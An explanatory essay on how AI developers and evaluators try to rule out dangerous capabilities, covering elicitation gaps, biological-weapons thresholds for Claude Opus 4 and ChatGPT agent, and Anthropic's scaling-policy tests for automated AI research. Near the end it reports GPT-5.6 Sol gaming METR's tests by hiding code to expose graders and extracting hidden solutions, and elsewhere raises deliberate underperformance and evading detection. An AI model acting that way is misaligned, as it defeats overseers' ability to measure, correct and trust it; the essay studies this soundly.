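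This method only partly solves the problem of sample size. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a catastrophic risk. Across all the sizes tested, the forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, and they depend heavily on which ten prompts happened to rank highest. The method also assumes that users will draw their prompts from the same distribution as the evaluators and will not adapt when they fail, but a determined attacker will adapt.

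### Whether the model is able at all

A model may give few harmful answers because it doesn't know how to do the harmful thing, or because it knows and refuses. Test sets such as AdvBench mostly measure refusal. An inability argument, however, holds only if no method of elicitation would get the model to succeed. According to Kaur, a reproducible success is strong evidence that the model is capable, but a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, "whatever n is", so it barely changes the odds either way.

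Kaur's claim that failures hardly count assumes that a capable model would rarely show the ability, so it doesn't hold for all tests. Suppose a capable model would succeed in half of its attempts and an incapable one never would. Five failures in a row then divide the odds that the model is capable by 32. If a capable model would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, 520 failures lower the odds by about 5%, so Kaur's claim holds in that case.

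With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo never fully solved a buffer-overflow task, but with Naptime it solved every one within ten attempts. Failure in the original set-up therefore could not distinguish it from a model with no such ability. If another model failed ten times with Naptime, that would be good evidence that it was less able than GPT-4 Turbo, at least with those tools and that prompt. A different prompt might change the result, since one extra sentence nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score.

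Kaur applies the same idea to red teaming by skilled people. Suppose an expert campaign elicits the harm with probability 0.9 if the risk is elevated and 0.1 if it is acceptable. A campaign that fails to elicit the harm then divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. For a harm with a rate of 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds as much. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a developer worried about a rare and serious harm should improve its testers before it enlarges its test set.

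A failed campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the campaign succeeds more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence either way. If it succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% against acceptable ones, five failures are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the sharper procedure. Red teams like to report a high rate of successful attacks, but that rate alone doesn't show that their failures would be informative.

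An evaluator can easily overcount independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. An independent repetition would have to begin again with a different person or from a fresh start. The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure succeeds when the ability is there, which requires trying it on a model known to have the ability, called a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, and without it nobody can judge how much a null result proves. Even a good control would mislead if the model under test, unlike the control, underperformed on purpose.

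### How large the gaps have been since 2025

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the Naptime episode was extreme but not an isolated case. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines how much an attacker could improve an agent that initially solved 58% of a set of hacking exercises on average. With less than $36 of computing, the gain could exceed 40%.

Evaluators limit how much text a model may read and write during a test. They measure this budget in tokens, which are fragments of words. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same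 amount. Older models gained less from larger budgets, so evaluators who keep a fixed budget that was adequate for those models will underestimate newer ones.

The limit also has the greatest effect on the tasks that matter most. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, finds that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a capped test cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the leading models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. If a policy set its threshold at a working day, the same models would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

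The gap varies a great deal by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budgets on seven benchmarks well above their usual levels. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge across many fields), but by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (programming) and HealthBench (medicine). The larger average gains are uncertain because the spread around them is almost as large as the gains themselves, and the mathematics sample had only 12 problems. SWE-Bench Pro had less room to improve because its usual budget was already generous.

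A score that has stopped rising as the token budget grows is better evidence of a limit than one that is still rising when the test ends. Failures on cybersecurity tests are therefore weak evidence, because all ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But a score that has stopped rising shows only that a larger budget doesn't help. On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing, while letting the models submit several answers and keeping the best one added 14 points.

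Feedback also raises scores. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, further submissions added 25 points, compared with 9 without feedback. This is a fair condition in cybersecurity, because an attacker who runs an exploit can see whether it worked. It would be too generous in a field where checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory. Larger budgets do not always help in security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that they raise scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but on a benchmark for defenders the extra money often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the crucial clue.

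Sometimes a model fails a test before reaching the part that measures the ability in question. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. A newer version completed the whole attack. The model had changed between the tests, so the first failure was not purely a gap in elicitation, but it would still have been a poor basis for ruling out the ability.

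### Matching the attacker

An evaluator worried about misuse only needs to find what attackers could get out of a model, not the absolute limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses and still find none, the attackers probably won't find any either. This is the best reply to their own argument about upper bounds, and it makes the inability standard attainable in principle for misuse.

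As long as the weights stay private, evaluators have some advantages over attackers in drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities, since only evaluators can fine-tune it for the dangerous task or test a version without refusal training. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, whose skills are secret and therefore hard to estimate. While models are less skilled than human experts, a capable state may find it easier to do the work itself, unless the model lets it automate an attack on a large scale.

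They nevertheless considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to bring out the models' full capabilities. Later cost figures support the second concern. An average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60, so an evaluator cannot justify a small budget by saying that criminals could not afford a larger one. Evaluators spend much more in total because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

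*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they show that their elicitation matches what attackers could do, and gives one company 50% on this criterion. The company's policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but did not show that these methods were thorough enough or connect them to what an attacker might do. The comparison is even harder in biology and chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations in these fields usually examine one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, and that it is unclear whether the results overestimate or underestimate the risk.

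When a misaligned model acts on its own, evaluators have no attacker whose efforts they can try to match. The model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. Fine-tuning would not necessarily expose those abilities, because evaluators can train a model only on examples they have. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a kind of security vulnerability nobody has seen before.

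## Biological weapons and the move from "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

By the spring of 2025, the large AI developers had settled on much the same threshold for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six members of the industry group. All six set the threshold at roughly the point where a model could significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. Each company had to judge for itself what counted as significant, and the companies measured the help against different baselines. Anthropic's baseline was the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI's was the tools available in 2021.

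Until May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under its baseline safeguards. It then found that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, and two months later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grades its safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). Under ASL-2, the baseline, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added protection against persistent misuse and against theft by most groups other than states. A model required ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

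The most direct evidence came from an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who don't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, though every participant made critical errors.

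Opus 4 had therefore raised scores by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic's analysis put the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. The model was within the limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible given such a small trial. The factor would have reached 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points around the 25% average.

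The trial could hardly have had the opposite result. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have been only a fourfold improvement, and no model could have reached the factor of 5. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached that either, because a perfect plan would have gained only 0.75.

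Several other tests had explicit pass marks, and their results were mixed. Anthropic distinguishes results that rule out a model having crossed a threshold from results that rule it in by showing that the model has crossed it. The two long virology tasks had a mark for each, and scores between the two marks called for further evaluation.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
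| First long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 64% | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades screening | Success with one pathogen | Failed | Failed |

Opus 4 passed the higher mark on one virology task. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. Anthropic thought the grading of those questions was unreliable, however. Another test, of virology questions with images, was saturated, since even Sonnet 3.7 beat the human experts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also made errors that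 would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and the experts it surveyed disagreed. It also acknowledged that it did not know how far uplift in a written exercise carries over to the real world, which it used a probabilistic model to estimate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not asserting that the model was risky, but it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

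### Who has to prove what

Kaplan's reasoning followed a rule Anthropic had already written down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed a model to stay under ASL-2 only if the company could make a positive case that the model was well below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The case had much the same parts as the standard inability argument: the likely routes to harm, tests for the necessary skills, elicitation that matched a realistic attacker's, and a forecast of how much the results might still improve.

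Tests can produce good evidence that a model is below a threshold, good evidence that it is above, or neither. Anthropic's rule requires the stronger safeguards when results are inconclusive, whereas a rule that made critics prove the danger would allow release with ordinary ones. Anthropic anticipated in the policy that there might be a long period in which it could not rule out that its models had reached the threshold, even though they were not demonstrably close to it.

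The developer bears the burden because one of the two possible mistakes is much more harmful than the other. If leaving a dangerous model without strong safeguards would do a hundred times as much damage as putting them on a harmless one, a developer should apply them whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above about 1%. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly consider a missed danger in an uplift study worse than a false alarm. Filters do add computing costs, though, and they sometimes block legitimate biologists, so Anthropic set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted.

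The rule still left Anthropic to decide what counted as ruling out, as its treatment of Sonnet 4 shows. On both virology tasks, the model scored between the mark for ruling out a dangerous capability and the mark for ruling it in. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the higher mark, and released it under ASL-2. A score below that mark does not show that the model lacks the capability, so on these tasks, at least, Anthropic had gone back to requiring proof of danger instead of proof of inability. It had other grounds for the release. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, and the factor in the uplift study was only 1.70, though that study had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

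### Safeguards prepared in advance

Anthropic had stronger safeguards ready when the tests on Opus 4 proved inconclusive because it had started work on them early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and that after releasing it the company decided to put its next, most advanced model under stronger protection whether or not testing showed the need.

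The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material. They initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them chiefly against universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's defences, because it expected an attacker to need help over many conversations. It also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks and monitored conversations after the fact. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make files as large as the weights slow to steal.

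Without this preparation, the policy would have required interim measures of equal strength. If those had also been impossible, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model or even delete its weights. A company facing that choice has a strong motive to read ambiguous results as clearly ruling out the dangerous capability, so having the safeguards ready probably made the evaluation more honest and the release safer.

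The safeguards brought a different kind of uncertainty, because the safety of the released model now depended on how well they worked. Outside testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it fixed, and it acknowledged that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. Further capability tests could show whether the safeguards were necessary, but not whether they worked. Anthropic said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

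### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classes it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and chose the classification as a precaution.

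OpenAI had less direct evidence than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the same month, lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. OpenAI relied on question sets and specialists' opinions. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, a test on which even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score. When OpenAI asked for written corrections to faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat every other model tested but scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

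SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, found a clearer gain on work that required searching many publications. It picked ten very hard questions of this type, and the agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Two of SecureBio's other tests coincided with an apparent change to the product. The agent began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of a long series of searches and calculations, and it scored below o3. Those scores are a poor guide to what the model could do when working normally.

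Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They thought it could be of considerable help, especially to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Undergraduates would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could have set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI said it chose the classification because small gains had accumulated. Its previous models had already been on the cusp of the High level, and recent improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across. Considering these gains together avoids a problem with comparing each model only to its predecessor, which could let a developer pass the threshold without any single release appearing to do so. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound on the model's ability. It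 soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary classification in nearly the same words.

*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post on the system card, was more critical. It called on OpenAI to say whether it claimed to have put its own High-level security controls in place, and noted that the company had said nothing about misalignment. The complaint about security is serious because once a developer stops claiming inability, outsiders need to know about the safeguards at least as much as the test scores. OpenAI did describe its protections against misuse, and Fortune (2025) reported that they included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review.

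### Novices in a real laboratory

The written tests behind both decisions could not show whether a novice with a model could do the physical work. In 2025 Anthropic and others ran hands-on laboratory studies, but these were small, short or both. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published the largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory either with language models or with only the internet. The tasks modelled parts of viral reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which group was which.

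Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

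The trial is good evidence against the most alarming predictions about the models of mid-2025. If those models had made novices five times as likely to complete the sequence, about 25 people in the model group should have completed it, but only four did. The trial also found no evidence that models helped anyone finish, though participants who had them made somewhat more progress on intermediate steps.

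The trial falls well short of showing that the models gave no dangerous help. A standard approximation for two groups of this size gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of completion rates, so a doubling remains possible. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals, attributes the trial's low statistical power to the large number of people who failed in both groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety use an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole plausible range of effects lies inside limits set in advance. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't meet that standard, because a small or very difficult trial can produce it even when there is a real effect.

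Modest help with single tasks could also compound. If a project needed three tasks and a model made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The factor would be 0.4 at the lower end of the interval and 18 at the upper end. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, and success rates cannot exceed 100%, but the calculation shows why it is hard to estimate risk from the effect on each task.

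Models have helped novices more with work on paper or on a computer than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the trial alongside a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together with Anthropic's planning study, this suggests that a lack of practical skill still held many novices back in 2025, even after models had supplied much of the knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum had cautioned that better information might not be enough without a laboratory and materials. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer would find it hard to base a lasting inability argument on it, because a later model might be better at guiding novices through laboratory work.

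No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have reported results. The nearest substitute is a small planning exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, a competing model, did. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the small sample and one extreme result, both of which it acknowledged, are reasons to leave the question open. A year earlier, Anthropic was more cautious about its own small study, treating a result within its limit as too uncertain to rely on. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

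### Inability at a higher threshold

In May 2025, the standard worked as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied them when it could no longer support the claim of inability, before anyone had demonstrated harm. But its policy also required it to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, so it made a new claim that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

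The evidence for the second claim was thinner. One outside expert spent two days discussing weapons design with versions of the model and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored clearly below the lower mark on four of six computational biology tasks. It also scored 45% on a set of questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms. These questions had no measured human baseline, though their designers expected experts to score around 10%. Anthropic regarded this test as only weak evidence, since it was reassuring mainly because Opus 4 had scored only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, which got 41%. Anthropic's overall judgement that Opus 4 was far from the higher threshold was plausible, but mostly because the gap appeared to be large.

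ASL-3 itself relied on that judgement. Its security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programmes' ability to do harm. The ASL-3 safeguards were therefore adequate only if the model had not reached the next capability threshold.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

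- **Non-novel weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

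Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had reached the first threshold but not the second. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

The two statements are consistent, because a model can make a capable team much more effective without replacing a world-leading specialist. But they amount to a smaller claim of inability than Anthropic made for Opus 4. The 2025 threshold referred to substantial uplift for a state programme. A finding of significant uplift for well-resourced actors comes close to that wording, although such actors need not be state programmes. The model remains below the threshold as it is now worded.

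The finding also makes theft of the weights a greater concern. For models that cross the second threshold, the 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and misuse them catastrophically. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that recommendation on its own, but it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

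## Anthropic's scaling policy and the attempt to rule out automated AI research

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, no company had published a framework of this kind before, and 11 others have since. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the policy beyond weapons to cover the danger that a model could take over the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of its own successors. Anthropic tried to rule out this ability with tests, as it had with biological weapons, but by February 2026 most of those tests were no longer informative.

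### A finding that gave permission to continue

In its post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability. Anthropic specified the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about what stronger models could do. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. In May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

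A company that has promised not to continue without safeguards can continue either by finishing them or by finding that its model does not need them. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy tied that finding to tests specified in advance, with a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and a dangerous one. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

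The old method had not worked especially well. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

The affirmative case replaced a visible pass mark with a judgement about whether an argument was good enough. This made little difference while models clearly failed their tests, because the argument rested mostly on their scores.

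### AI research as a dangerous capability

Anthropic added AI research to the policy in the same revision. It reasoned that a model able to advance AI development significantly could bring unpredictable progress, faster than the company could evaluate it. The revision also stopped treating autonomous replication, which METR's team had tested for in GPT-4, as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. A model that could replicate itself would now prompt further evaluation and faster preparation instead.

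In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic did not have to write this case as long as it could find that the model was unable to do an entry-level researcher's job.

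### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as strong in software engineering and in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps using tools. Much AI research requires the same skills. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations of AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out the next level. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that an experimental set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task, where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

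When a model scores high on such tasks, its developer cannot use them to show that the model is unable to replace a researcher. The score does not prove that the model could replace one, because a researcher's job involves more than any test covers. Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey instead of these tasks.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of that survey, because Anthropic let METR see the questions. Sixteen employees took part. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Five of the 16 initially chose an option above the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had been forecasting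 an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

That report was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question. METR suggested saying that 15 participants had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, so it dropped the objection from its updated review.

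METR's more serious objection was to the survey's answer options. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as fifteen who put it at 1%, so no one could tell from the results whether the possibility was remote or substantial. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it contacted again, although METR saw only summaries of those exchanges. Even a neutral follow-up would have been one-sided, because nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question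 and answered too low.

METR also doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately, given its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity. *The Memo* quotes Anthropic staff's estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this spread must reflect differences between jobs. A larger survey would reduce the effect of individual mistakes but would not correct an error the whole staff shared, such as underestimating what a new model could do with better tools.

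The survey also asked whether AI could replace researchers altogether, which is more than AI would need to do to be dangerous. It could accelerate progress dramatically if, for example, it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR considered this a significant gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating an important field. This is better evidence than the survey, but the months of public use came after the release and so could not have justified the decision to release. METR's measurement was also imprecise. Understanding AI, a newsletter,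 notes that METR's estimate of the length of software task the model could handle ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained to set an upper limit.

In the first part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for going ahead based on a staff survey, though he thought every other company's system was worse. In the second part, he called the release correct but said that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers about a stronger model.

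Anthropic had already conceded much of this. On 10 February it wrote in its log that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. The report addressed questions that an affirmative case about misalignment would have had to address, so Anthropic took much of the precaution required at AI R&D-4 while maintaining that the model was below that threshold.

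If Anthropic had strictly applied the rule it followed for Opus 4 and biological weapons, it would probably have placed Opus 4.6 over the AI R&D-4 threshold. Saturated tests and a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%" are hardly a positive case that a model is well below a threshold.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators had trouble too. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tasks as programming work that takes people from a few minutes to a whole day.

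Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR would run on its final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected solution. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

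| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The results differ so much because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Failures on long tasks lower the estimate, and if METR counts them as successes, little remains to limit it. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

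None of these methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task within the rules, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. METR's standard method produces the lowest figure, so it is the least cautious of the three for ruling out an ability. Sol's tendency to cheat made its ability harder to measure, because a capability evaluation depends on the model attempting the task as set. METR adds that its prompts and instructions may influence how often a model cheats.

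METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that other leading models were not close to automating AI research.

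A trend is fair evidence about an ordinary release but much weaker evidence for ruling out an exceptional one, which is largely what developers commission evaluations to catch. METR's conclusion is plausible mainly because the threshold is so high. Even 270 hours is less than seven working weeks, and a model that could complete well-defined software tasks of that length might still be unable to replace a whole research organisation. But nobody has established what time horizon would be enough for that, so the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

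The published judgement does not settle whether Sol had reached High, OpenAI's lower threshold, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models had. METR asked readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on private information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions.

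METR had concentrated on capability because it thought that current models' limited capabilities, more than their alignment, kept the risk of losing control of them down. It recorded that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did so, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones too. METR said that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Checking for that would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which pre-release evaluators do not normally have.

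### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after its note on Opus 4.6, Anthropic completely rewrote its scaling policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

Anthropic now had a single threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The company had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way in practice. It dropped AI R&D-4, which it had found so hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. As Williams and Freund point out, it also dropped the commitment to produce an affirmative case when a model reached that threshold.

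Version 3.0 of the policy still addressed misalignment, through a new category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sensitive assets to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. Anthropic promised to describe these systems' capabilities and propensities, its own monitoring, and the overall level of risk. This commitment requires Anthropic to report the risk, whereas the affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced it to an acceptable level.

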